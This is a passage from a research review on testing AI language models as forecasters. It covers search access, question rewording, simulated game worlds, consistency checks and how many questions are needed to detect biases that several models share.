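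Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. The predicted and actual effects correlated strongly, even for studies not yet public at the model's cutoff. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, put the overall correlation at 0.85. But the predictions systematically overestimated the size of the effects, an error that a high correlation can hide.

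Newer models may largely avoid this error. In the economics experiments, Vivalt found that when Astra, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 predicted an effect one unit larger, the reported effect was 0.86 to 0.90 units larger on average. The two studies differ too much to attribute the improvement to the models alone, since GPT-4 simulated individual participants and the newer models forecast the effects directly.

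The best evidence that the same unpublished results are difficult for different models comes from neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) took 200 abstracts from recent journal articles and altered the findings in a copy of each. Models and human experts had to pick out the original. A model's choice was the version whose text it predicted better. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, and the experts 63.4%. Several checks found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and the models did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones.

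The difficulty of the 200 items correlated at 0.75 on average between pairs of models, but only 0.15 between models and people. The second figure is probably too low, because each item received only about five human answers, which makes the measure of human difficulty very noisy. Even if the true correlation were twice as high, the models would still resemble each other much more than they resembled the experts. To look for a shared blind spot, researchers could collect more human answers on the items that most models got wrong. If experts did well on one kind of these items, the models probably missed something that was available to them.

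AI research can supply similar questions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) has language models predict which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks, and it includes unpublished projects from a study of AI-generated ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has a dataset of 11,488 pairs of ideas, but they come from public leaderboards, so models may remember some of the results. Unpublished pairs that compare a person's idea with an AI model's would be especially useful. If evaluators consistently overestimated the AI model's ideas, they would share a bias that matters whenever AI models judge each other's work.

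### Thinly documented places and languages

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that models forecast conflict less accurately for places that receive little news coverage than for places that receive a lot, and that they reasoned differently about the two groups. Adding ACLED's event counts made the forecasts for places with little coverage worse. GPT-4o's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell to 0.168, far below that of logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

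This result suggests that GPT-4o's main difficulty was interpreting the evidence. It is a promising candidate for a shared blind spot because a simpler method did better. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and researchers would need to repeat the test with several current ones.

Forecasts of field experiments may show a similar weakness. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 experiments. The models were 78% accurate overall, but less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes what seems to be a later version of the work, with 319 experiments, and also reports lower accuracy for non-Western contexts. All of these experiments had already been published. The models may have memorized more of the Western ones, which would produce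 the same gap even if they reasoned equally well about both.

Researchers can separate the effect of poor documentation from other causes by asking the same question about different places. For example, they could ask whether protests will increase next month in ten countries with heavy news coverage and ten with little, using thresholds that are equally difficult to reach. If the evaluators' forecasts are 0.02 above a statistical reference in the first group and 0.12 above it in the second, a general tendency to expect more protests cannot explain the difference.

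ACLED's records miss some protests, but steady under-reporting does little harm here because the threshold comes from the same records. Sudden changes in reporting are more serious. If a government shuts down the internet, recorded protests may fall while actual protests rise. Researchers can reduce this risk by adding outcomes that do not depend on reporters, such as river levels or electricity production.

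Questions about local matters should also come from local writers. *MultiLoKo* (2025) tests knowledge in 31 languages, with 500 questions per language written to be relevant to its speakers and others translated from English. Even the best models' scores on local and translated questions could differ by more than 20 percentage points. Forecasting differs from factual knowledge, but the gap suggests that translating an English question set will not show how well evaluators understand local events.

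Evaluators may agree about a thinly documented subject because they all lack information about it. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) argues that models asked about poorly documented countries are likely to invent figures, give generic descriptions or refuse to answer. If five evaluators have no information about a district election and all use the usual success rate of incumbents, they will agree without having analysed the election. Comparing their forecasts with those of a local panel would show whether they missed something.

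Search may not give the evaluators independent information either, since *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

### Simulated worlds

A computer game can produce outcomes that no training data contain. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight. Models read a report on the first 60 turns and answered questions about later ones, such as whether a civilization called Komi would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The main test had 4,655 Yes-or-No questions about 11 worlds. Separate questions about turn 60 checked whether the models could read the report, and the nine models examined most closely made almost no mistakes on these.

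The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 0.5. Irreducible uncertainty alone cannot push the expected score above 0.25, so either the models made substantial errors or they were unlucky. With only 11 worlds, luck could explain a fair amount of the result.

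Researchers can check whether evaluators share an error by restarting a simulated game from turn 60 many times with different random numbers, which is impossible with real events. Lee, Merrill and Karger propose such reruns as a future scoring method. If Komi exceeds 25 cities in 140 of 200 runs, the true probability is about 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.03. Five evaluators that all answered 0.9 would then clearly have made the same error, whatever happened in the original game.

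The results may not carry over to real events. Freeciv's opponents follow fixed rules, and models may have learned from strategy guides common opinions about how such games develop. Across 30 models, scores on the game had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's data-series questions.

Simulation can also answer questions about what a change would cause, because researchers can alter a saved game and run it both with and without the change. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, did this in Freeciv with changes such as adding money to a civilization's treasury. They measured how well a model predicted the size of the effects:

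capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the actual effects)

Suppose a gift of gold leaves a civilization 100 gold richer forty turns later. A model that predicts an effect of 300 is off by 200, so it scores 1 − 200/100, or −1, while a model that predicts no effect scores 0. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, and nine scored below −0.3. Most of them predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but they changed their forecasts about as much after placebo edits, which have little or no effect on the game, as after real edits.

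This is a strong candidate for a shared blind spot, because the models could have scored higher by predicting no effect. Knowledge of the game seems to help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and +0.13 with tools and a manual, although the manual included regularities from 447 other game worlds that the models had not seen.

The problem may depend on how researchers describe the change. Lee, Merrill and Karger also tried a placebo, and Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was almost the same with it (0.165) as without it (0.169). The two results do not necessarily conflict, because an average score can stay the same while individual forecasts move up and down. Comparing the individual forecasts before and after the placebo would show whether Opus 4.5 over-reacted too.

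## Experiments that vary the information or wording of the same question

An outcome can show that five evaluators were wrong, but not why. They may have lacked a fact, trusted a mistaken article, misread the question or been unlucky. Researchers can't rerun a real event, but they can ask the same evaluators the same question twice, changing only one thing, such as whether the evaluators can search the news. The outcome is the same both times, so luck can't explain a consistent difference between the forecasts.

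Forecasts also vary between runs of the same prompt, so researchers should run each version several times. Suppose five evaluators forecast about 0.80 without search and about 0.45 with it, and repeating the same prompt moves a forecast by only 0.05. The high forecasts then came from missing information, and all five evaluators had made similar assumptions in its place.

### Four levels of search access

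Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with FABench, the set of 287 questions that includes the *Moana* case. The forecast date for every question is July 1, 2026. Eight models answered the questions under four conditions:

- without search;
- with an archive of about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all dating from before the forecast date;
- with live web search, after an AI reviewer had screened out pages containing later information;
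- with both the archive and the web.

The table gives their scores on the Brier Index, where a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50 and higher is better. Some models declined a few questions, mostly political ones, so the columns don't cover exactly the same questions.

| Model | No search | Archive | Web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
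| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

The archive alone produced most of the gain, and leaks cannot explain that part because the archive's pages predate the outcomes. Web search did slightly better than the archive for all eight models, perhaps because it reaches company and government pages that a news archive lacks. A few leaks may also have helped. When the reviewer rechecked 3,087 pages with more effort, it found later information in 14 that it had passed the first time.

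Models forecast no better with both sources than with one. When a model's three forecasts with search all had different scores, the one made with both sources was the best 32% of the time and the worst 32% of the time, close to the one third expected by chance. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so part of any change between conditions on a single question is random variation.

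Models also differ widely in how much they use search. With both sources available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read about nine pages per question, while Opus 5.5 read fewer than one. Across the eight models, those that read more pages tended to gain more from search (rank correlation 0.83). If evaluators still make an error when they can search, researchers should check the logs to see whether the evaluators read anything that could have corrected it. Giving every evaluator the same documents, as Liptay and colleagues did with their research summaries, avoids this problem.

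### Errors that search corrected, caused or left alone

Wang and colleagues counted a question as a failure when the eight models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25. Compared with no search, access to both sources corrected 41 failures and caused 11 new ones. With or without search, the models failed on 76 questions and succeeded on the other 159. If search made no difference, random variation would produce about as many new failures as corrections, so 41 corrections against 11 new failures is good evidence that search helps overall. The result for any one question is less certain, because a small change in the average score can move it past 0.25.

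Search corrected a shared error in forecasts of the Bank of Korea's July 2026 interest rate decision. Without search, the models lacked recent facts and all extended the trend, predicting that the bank would hold its rate again. With any form of search, they found reports of a split vote on the bank's committee and guidance from its governor, and none gave a hold a probability above 0.30.

Wang and colleagues also read the research logs for eight questions and found three errors that search can cause or leave in place:

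- **Trusting an unofficial report over a newer official statement.** With only web search, four models gave at least 0.50 to the Indian space launch that missed its deadline, and two of them cited a launch window from social media. With the archive alone, no model went above 0.40, and with both sources only the two Qwen models stayed above 0.30.
- **Following a mistaken consensus.** Search returned the industry's optimistic forecasts for *Moana*, so it could not correct the models' own optimism.
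- **Applying evidence to the wrong case.** Search lowered every model's probability that the US Mint would release a Trump coin in time, because it led them to the gold coin's schedule.

The launch forecasts were wrong when the models used only the web and mostly recovered when they also had the archive, so the social media report is a likely cause. The *Moana* forecasts were too high under every condition, so comparing the conditions doesn't point to a cause. Researchers could create a more useful comparison by removing the optimistic forecasts from the search results and leaving the pessimistic ones.

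The logs come from an earlier run and the probabilities from the final one, so the recorded reasons may not explain these probabilities. The launch may also be unusual, since 7 of the 11 failures that search caused were on finance questions.

### Luck and the 76 persistent failures

The 76 persistent failures are 26% of the questions, but they need not all be shared blind spots, because luck alone would produce about as many. A single forecaster's Brier score on a question is worse than 0.25 whenever it favours the wrong side, and a calibrated forecaster with an average confidence of 74% in the side it favours will be wrong on 26% of questions. If its confidence is exactly 74% every time, its expected Brier score is 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.192, which is 56.1 on the index. The eight models averaged 56.4 with both sources, which is close to that score.

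The comparison is rough, because the 76 depend on an average over eight models and on failure under both conditions. Calibration provides another check. Wang and colleagues sorted each model's forecasts into ten probability ranges and compared the forecasts in each range with how often the events happened. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were off by 0.058 on average. On 287 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with forecasts spread evenly over the ranges would be off by about 0.06 by chance. Opus 5.5 was off by 0.110, so luck explains less of its failures.

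On 28 of the 76 questions, no model beat a constant forecast of 0.5. This isn't strong evidence of a blind spot either, because the count mainly reflects how often the models agreed. If all eight had given identical, well-judged forecasts, then whenever one failed to beat 0.5, all of them would have failed.

Market prices are a better guide. Wang and colleagues matched 54 questions to Polymarket contracts and blocked prediction-market sites so the models could not copy the prices. When given both sources, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. On these questions, any blind spots those models shared were small, offset by strengths elsewhere, or also shared by the traders.

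How the questions were chosen may also have added failures. AI agents wrote most of them, and the agents responsible for geopolitics, sports, culture, weather and some of the health questions searched the open web, where some outcomes were already visible. An agent that has read about a film's poor opening may be more likely to ask about that film. A fixed rule set the threshold for *Moana* at its predecessor's opening, but agents could still pick films with surprising results. The evidence for this effect is mixed. Culture and weather had the lowest average scores with both sources, at 49.1 and 49.8, but health had the highest, at 63.2.

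### Adding ten news snippets

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) chose the evidence themselves instead of letting the models search. They gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created. The table shows the four models' average accuracy on the 25 questions in each category.

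| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

News seems to have helped with finance and sports and hurt with technology and entertainment, although a change of 12 points is only three questions out of 25. In FABench, search also helped with finance and did not help with geopolitics, but it raised scores on technology and culture by more than five points. The results may differ because FABench's newer models chose their own searches and could read whole pages, while Karkar and Chopra's models saw only the snippets returned by a search for the question's text.

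Accuracy is safer to use here than the published Brier scores, because at least one of those scores appears to be wrong. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news. The squared error is at most 0.25 for a forecast on the right side of 50% and at most 1 for a forecast on the wrong side, so GPT-4.1's Brier score could not have exceeded 0.34, but Karkar and Chopra report 0.40. The models stated their confidence in the answer they chose, and the scoring may have treated a confident No as a confident Yes.

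Karkar and Chopra identify three ways in which news led models astray, with an example of each:

- **Recency bias.** A model was asked on June 11, 2025, whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 two days later. Its probability rose from 0.34 to 0.54 after it read about record highs near 6,000, and the index finished lower.
- **Rumour overweighting.** A model raised its probability of US tariffs on China above 150% by the end of June from 0.12 to 0.42. They stayed below that level.
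- **Definition drift.** Asked whether MATS applications would open in March, a model first took MATS to be an academic programme and gave 0.58. After seeing the news snippets, it took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show and gave 0.35. The academic programme was the right one, and its applications did open in March.

The examples vary in strength. The S&P 500 needed to rise by about 0.8% in two days. If it typically moves by 1% a day, the chance of that is about 29%, so 0.54 was probably too high. The tariff forecast is harder to fault, because news reports that tariffs had already reached as much as 145% were a good reason to raise it. Karkar and Chopra describe that model as switching from No to Yes, but both answers they publish are No. They also don't count how often each error occurred, so all three are candidates for further tests.

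Researchers could easily test for definition drift by using the acronym in one version of a question and the full name in another. If five evaluators go wrong only with the acronym, they know enough about the subject but are misreading the acronym.

### Asking about the opposite outcome

Asking whether a bill will fail, as well as whether it will pass, isolates a lean towards whatever outcome the question describes. Suppose the true probability that the bill passes is q. An evaluator overestimates bills' chances by b, and also adds a to the probability of any outcome it is asked about. Its two forecasts are

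F(pass) = q + b + a

F(fail) = 1 − q − b + a

They add up to 1 + 2a, so

a = (F(pass) + F(fail) − 1) / 2

If the evaluator gives 0.60 to the bill passing and 0.50 to it failing, the lean is 0.05. Paleka and colleagues treat one minus the reverse forecast as a second forecast of the original event. Here the second forecast is 0.50, and averaging it with the original 0.60 removes the lean and gives 0.55. If the corrected forecasts are still too high over many bills, the evaluator overestimates how often bills pass. The same test could show whether the models that expected too many events in Bosse and colleagues' study were reacting to the wording or misjudging the events.

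In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it ForecastBench questions and their opposites separately. The sum of the two probabilities typically differed from 1 by about 28 percentage points on market questions and 13 on data-series questions. These figures come from squared errors, which don't show whether the totals were too high or too low.

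Some of the inconsistency was noise. Averaging ten runs of each question reduced the squared violations by 42%, counting both opposites and sets of three or more alternatives. If it had all been independent noise, the reduction would have been about 90%. Roughly half of the inconsistency therefore persisted from run to run, so it is worth checking whether other evaluators show it in the same direction.

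Each version of a question should go into a separate chat, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them, which hides the effect of the wording. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on 30 sets of related ForecastBench questions, including opposites, shifted thresholds and different descriptions of the same event. When the models answered in separate chats, more than half of the sets contained a contradiction for almost every model and type of test. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4.

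An evaluator can also pass these tests without any relevant knowledge. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a system that always assigns a probability of one third to each of three options and two thirds to its negation. The study also had no paraphrase control, a version of the question that changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether an evaluator has trouble with negation or reacts to any change in wording.

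### Moving the threshold

Changing a number in a question shows whether evaluators take the number into account or judge mainly by the subject. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts fail the consequence check because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%.

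GPT-5.1 made few large errors of this kind. The less likely event's probability exceeded the more likely one's by an average of 2.0 percentage points on market questions and 1.7 on data-series questions, with correctly ordered pairs counted as zero. But an evaluator can get the order right and still hardly react to the threshold. For the share price in the earlier examples, the chance of a rise above 5% in a month is 16%, and the chance of a rise above 10% is 2.3%. Answers of 16% and 14% would be in the right order but much too close together. Researchers should therefore compare the size of the change with the change in a reference forecast.

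In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models up to 14 overlapping questions about a share's return on the next day. In one set of answers, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either of them. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. Moving each answer by 0.0111 would make them consistent. Andrews and Sarkar use this number as their measure of incoherence. It is the smallest amount that each forecast must be allowed to move to make the whole set consistent.

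The average was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, but the Brier scores of the 15 models ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Evaluators with similar Brier scores can therefore differ greatly in how consistent their answers are with one another.

Andrews and Sarkar then changed one part of GPT-OSS-120B's prompt at a time. Naming the company made its forecasts slightly less consistent, and adding a news headline made them much less consistent. Irrelevant details increased inconsistency up to tenfold. Listing how often past returns had fallen into each range reduced inconsistency, but telling the model to count those frequencies itself increased it. They tested only one model, so it is unclear whether the same details would make other evaluators' forecasts less consistent or push them in the same direction.

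### Changing names and dates

Changing a name or date while keeping the other facts shows whether evaluators rely on a reputation or a remembered outcome. In *SocietyBench* (2026), models forecast from timelines of real events, such as the dispute over banning TikTok, with the names replaced and the dates shifted. Restoring the real names and dates improved the models' calibration score by only 1.0 point on average. Memory of the events apparently helped little, although an average can hide larger changes in opposite directions.

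Removing names can also change a forecast for a good reason, because names carry information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), language models predicted companies' credit-rating downgrades less accurately from anonymised text. Keeping the numbers, or the names of companies and executives, restored more of the lost accuracy than keeping place names. The paper attributes about 41% of the loss to displaced evidence and 59% to distorted interpretation. A drop in accuracy after anonymisation therefore does not prove that a model had been relying on memory.

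Replacing a name with a comparable one is a cleaner test than deleting it. For example, researchers could present the same record of pay negotiations under the names of two unions with similar histories of striking. If five evaluators expect a strike from one union far more often than from the other, they are probably relying on its reputation. The altered question has no real outcome, so it can show how the name affects forecasts but not which forecast is more accurate. Researchers need the original question or a panel of labour specialists to judge accuracy.

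### Comparing stored reasons after resolution

Once the outcomes are known, researchers can compare the explanations the evaluators gave beforehand. They should use a list of possible errors drawn up in advance, such as ignoring the deadline or preferring an older source. Reviewers should not know which evaluator wrote each explanation or whether its forecast was right, because almost any reasoning looks careless once the forecast is known to be wrong. A second reviewer should check a sample of the explanations.

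Researchers should also check the explanations for successful forecasts, since a common way of reasoning will appear in most failures whether or not it causes them. Sharing a rare way of reasoning is much stronger evidence of a common cause than sharing a frequent one. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* found causal reasoning in 77% of human forecasters' explanations and statistical reasoning in 19%. If five evaluators independently used each at these rates, all five would use causal reasoning on 27% of questions, but statistical reasoning on only about 0.02%.

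Written reasons contain useful information. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to reconcile GPT-5.1's contradictory forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% with access to GPT-5.1's reasoning and by 2.7% with only the questions and probabilities. The reasoning evidently helped it decide which of the conflicting forecasts to rely on. However, some models give no reasons to compare. In Karkar and Chopra's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 gave only answers, even though the prompt asked for reasons.

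Models can also give the same reasons for forecasts they reached in different ways. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what they could have known before January 2023, then asked them about later events, some of which happened before the models' training cutoffs. For these pre-cutoff events, 98.8% of the explanations from models trained specifically to reason mentioned nothing from after the permitted date. These models still forecast them much better than events after the cutoffs, so they appear to have used knowledge that their explanations left out.

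Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data runs to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ends in September, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. Two evaluators could therefore give the same sensible argument for a forecast even if one produced the forecast by reasoning and the other by recalling the outcome.

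Evaluators can share a wrong forecast for different reasons. Researchers can test a stated reason by removing the evidence for it. For example, if four evaluators cite a launch window from a social media page, researchers can block that page and repeat the forecasts several times. Evaluators whose probabilities fall were relying on the page. If an evaluator's probability stays the same, it probably had another reason to expect a launch, even though it cited the page.

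## Choosing the mix of questions

Researchers can repeat a question with different evidence, but it still has only one outcome. The number of separate events in a question set therefore limits how small a shared bias the set can detect, and a few hundred questions are enough to test only a few candidate blind spots properly. Researchers do not seem to have compared mixes of questions by the shared errors they reveal, so the choice of mix has to rely on statistics and on evidence about each kind of question.

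### Which questions expose which errors

The table matches each candidate blind spot to the kind of question and the comparison most likely to expose it. "Measured" means researchers have made that comparison with AI models on that kind of question. "Argued" means there are good reasons to expect the comparison to work, but nobody seems to have tried it. Neither label means the blind spot exists.

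| Candidate blind spot | Kind of question | Comparison | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating a trend | Data series | A rise and a fall of the same size | Argued |
| Following a mistaken consensus | Markets | Price shown and price hidden | Measured |
| Expecting too many events to happen | Event calendars | Evaluators and an expert panel, on announced plans | Argued |
| Ignoring the time allowed | Events with a steady rate | One month and one year, in separate prompts | Argued |
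| Relying on outdated knowledge | Recent news | With and without a dated news archive | Measured |
| Applying evidence to the wrong case | News about easily confused cases | Abbreviation and full name | Argued |
| Giving ranges that are too narrow | Numerical questions from news | Stated 90% ranges and the share of outcomes inside them | Measured |
| Leaning towards the outcome named | Markets and data series | A question and its opposite | Measured |
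| Misjudging how events are connected | Pairs of data series | Forecast for the pair and the product of the separate forecasts | Measured, on 2024 models |
| Misreading poorly documented places | Thinly documented subjects | The same template in places with heavy and light news coverage | Argued |
| Reacting to irrelevant changes | Simulated worlds | A real change and a placebo | Measured |

Some measured comparisons don't settle the main question. Hiding the market price shows how strongly models follow the market, but not how often this leads them to a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. The comparisons that are only argued also have some evidence behind them. For example, on questions written from news, five models overestimated how often events would happen, but nobody seems to have tested this with announced plans from a calendar and a panel of experts.

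Most of the comparisons researchers have made need only computing time, while several untested ones need new experts, new questions or a long wait. A question set built around the comparisons that are easiest to run would therefore keep testing the same few errors.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose that evaluators' forecasts for a class of events are too high by b on average, and that the events have a true probability of q. The number of independent questions needed to detect the bias is

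n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q(1 − q) / b²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real bias of size b four times out of five. For a bias of 0.10 and events with a 30% probability, n is 7.85 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 165. Halving the bias to 0.05 quadruples n to about 660.

Comparing bias on two kinds of question takes more questions than measuring it on one, because luck affects both averages. To find out whether evaluators are 0.10 more biased on event-calendar questions than on market questions, researchers need about 330 questions of each kind.

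*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general version of this formula for comparing two models on the same test. The general version also accounts for asking each model the same question several times, which can help a lot with exam questions. In one of Miller's hypothetical examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

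Repeating each question helps much less with forecasts. If an evaluator's answers vary by about 0.10 from one attempt to the next, this noise adds 0.01 to the variance of 0.21 that comes from the outcome. Asking each question ten times removes most of that 0.01 and reduces the number of questions needed from 173 to 166.

Comparing the evaluators' forecasts with a reference forecast takes far fewer questions than scoring them against outcomes, because the randomness of outcomes doesn't affect the comparison. If the evaluators' average forecast differs from an expert panel's by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, about 18 questions are enough to detect the difference. This comparison can show that the evaluators and the panel disagree, but not which of them is right.

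Detecting a shared bias by comparing Brier scores takes many questions. Even if the evaluators' forecasts are exactly 0.10 too high on every question and the panel's are perfect, the two groups' expected scores differ by only 0.01, and detecting that difference takes about 660 questions. Signed errors would reveal the same bias with 165.

These formulas assume that averages over many questions roughly follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that confidence intervals based on this assumption are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. The paper studies answers marked right or wrong, but forecasts of Yes-or-No events depend on the same kind of outcome. If the formulas give a sample size below about 100, it is best treated as a rough guide.

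### Related questions count for less

All the numbers so far are for independent questions. If m questions in a cluster have errors with an average correlation of ρ, researchers need more questions by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten questions per cluster and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so detecting a bias of 0.10 takes about 610 questions instead of 165. A cluster with that correlation can never provide more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent questions, however many questions researchers add to it.

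A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. Miller examined an Anthropic model's score on MGSM, a test of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for correlation among the versions of each problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large. The variance was therefore about 3.5 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times as large. Forecasting questions within a cluster may be more or less closely related than these, so researchers should estimate the correlation from earlier rounds.

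A raw count of questions can be misleading. The dataset for Prophet Arena, the forecasting benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, has 72,136 markets, but they belong to only 1,367 events, such as which people Donald Trump would officially meet in 2025. If errors within an event have a correlation of 0.3, the markets are equivalent to fewer than 4,600 independent questions.

Questions about mutually exclusive outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose an evaluator gives each of 30 basketball teams a probability of winning the championship, and the probabilities add up to 1. Exactly one team wins, so the 30 signed errors add up to zero whatever the evaluator believes, and their average can't reveal a bias. Researchers could instead take only the favourite from each of many competitions and check whether favourites win as often as the evaluators expect.

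Metaculus proposed a simple rule in 2024 for logically related questions, such as whether a figure will exceed each of several thresholds. Each question in a group of N gets the weight

weight = log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

A group of three then counts as 1.5 questions, a group of six as 2.4 and a group of 64 as about six. Using this rule amounts to assuming correlations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 within these groups, respectively. Metaculus acknowledges that choosing weights is partly subjective, but giving every question full weight treats the questions as uncorrelated, which is usually a worse assumption.

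The choice can change the results considerably. One of Metaculus's own bots, which had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, ranked 13th when every question counted equally and 6th when Metaculus applied the weights. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions.

In a search for shared blind spots, limiting clusters of related questions from the start is better than correcting for them afterwards. If researchers can ask 120 questions about corporate mergers, they should ask one question about each of 120 mergers rather than ten about each of 12.

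### An example with 600 questions

Suppose researchers can write, forecast and resolve 600 questions. The table shows one way to divide them and the smallest bias researchers could detect in each group with 80% power. The power calculation assumes that each event has a 30% probability, the two questions on each data series have a correlation of 0.3, and all other questions are independent.

| Group | Questions | Equivalent independent questions | Smallest detectable bias | Smallest detectable bias, allowing for five tests |
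|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data series, two per series | 240 | 185 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Markets, price hidden | 120 | 120 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Event calendars | 120 | 120 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Long horizons | 60 | 60 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Thinly documented subjects | 60 | 60 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The last column matters because five tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm when no bias exists. Using a 1% threshold for each test keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the number of independent questions needed to detect a bias of 0.10 from 165 to about 245. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can correct for multiple comparisons and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole clusters.

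Each group can test only one or two candidates. The 240 data-series questions could ask whether recent trends will continue, with two dates for each of 120 series. The 120 event-calendar questions could all be about announced plans with deadlines. Splitting those 120 evenly among four classes of event would leave 30 questions per class, enough to reveal only a bias of about 0.23 or more.

Even the undivided group of 120 questions is rather small. The five models in Bosse and colleagues' study overestimated how often events would happen by roughly 0.08 to 0.13, and a test on 120 questions could easily miss a bias at the lower end of that range. Researchers mainly interested in announced plans should take questions from another group.

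The 60 long-horizon questions can be enough, despite their small number, because errors can be much larger over long periods. In the earlier example of a ruling coalition, the ten-year forecasts were off by 0.45, an error that 60 independent outcomes would easily reveal. The main drawback of these questions is the wait for their outcomes.

Sixty questions on thinly documented subjects are enough only if there is a good reference forecast. Without one, comparing these questions with the data-series group could detect a difference in bias only if it were about 0.19 or larger. With a statistical reference for both groups, and the same variation of 0.15 as before, about 35 questions in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.10. For subjects that have no such statistic, such as a local truce or an unusual court case, the researchers would need specialists to provide the reference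 forecast.

Market questions already have prices as a reference, and most data series have past values, so an expert panel would have to answer only the 120 event-calendar questions and perhaps the 60 on thinly documented subjects. All 180 together would be nearly twice the 99 questions that the Metaculus professionals answered in spring 2026, so the panel could well cost more than the rest of the project.

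Published tests also often use small groups of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test of the AIA Forecaster on 64 live market questions. The system's developers said that 64 were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

### Random and targeted samples

A targeted sample is much better than a random one at finding a blind spot, although a random sample can show how common the blind spot is. Suppose that 5% of the decisions on a large event calendar need approval from two bodies, and evaluators overestimate the chance that both will approve in time. A random sample of 600 decisions will contain about 30 of this type, which is too few to detect a bias of 0.10. Detecting it takes about 165, so a random sample would need about 3,300 decisions.

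Researchers who suspect this bias can instead choose 165 decisions that need double approval. They will probably find the bias if it exists, but they won't learn how much it affects the evaluators' average forecast over the whole calendar. For that they must also know what share of decisions need double approval, which they can estimate without waiting for outcomes. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen decisions need it, the share is probably between about 3% and 9%. At a share of 5%, a bias of 0.10 raises the average forecast by only 0.005.

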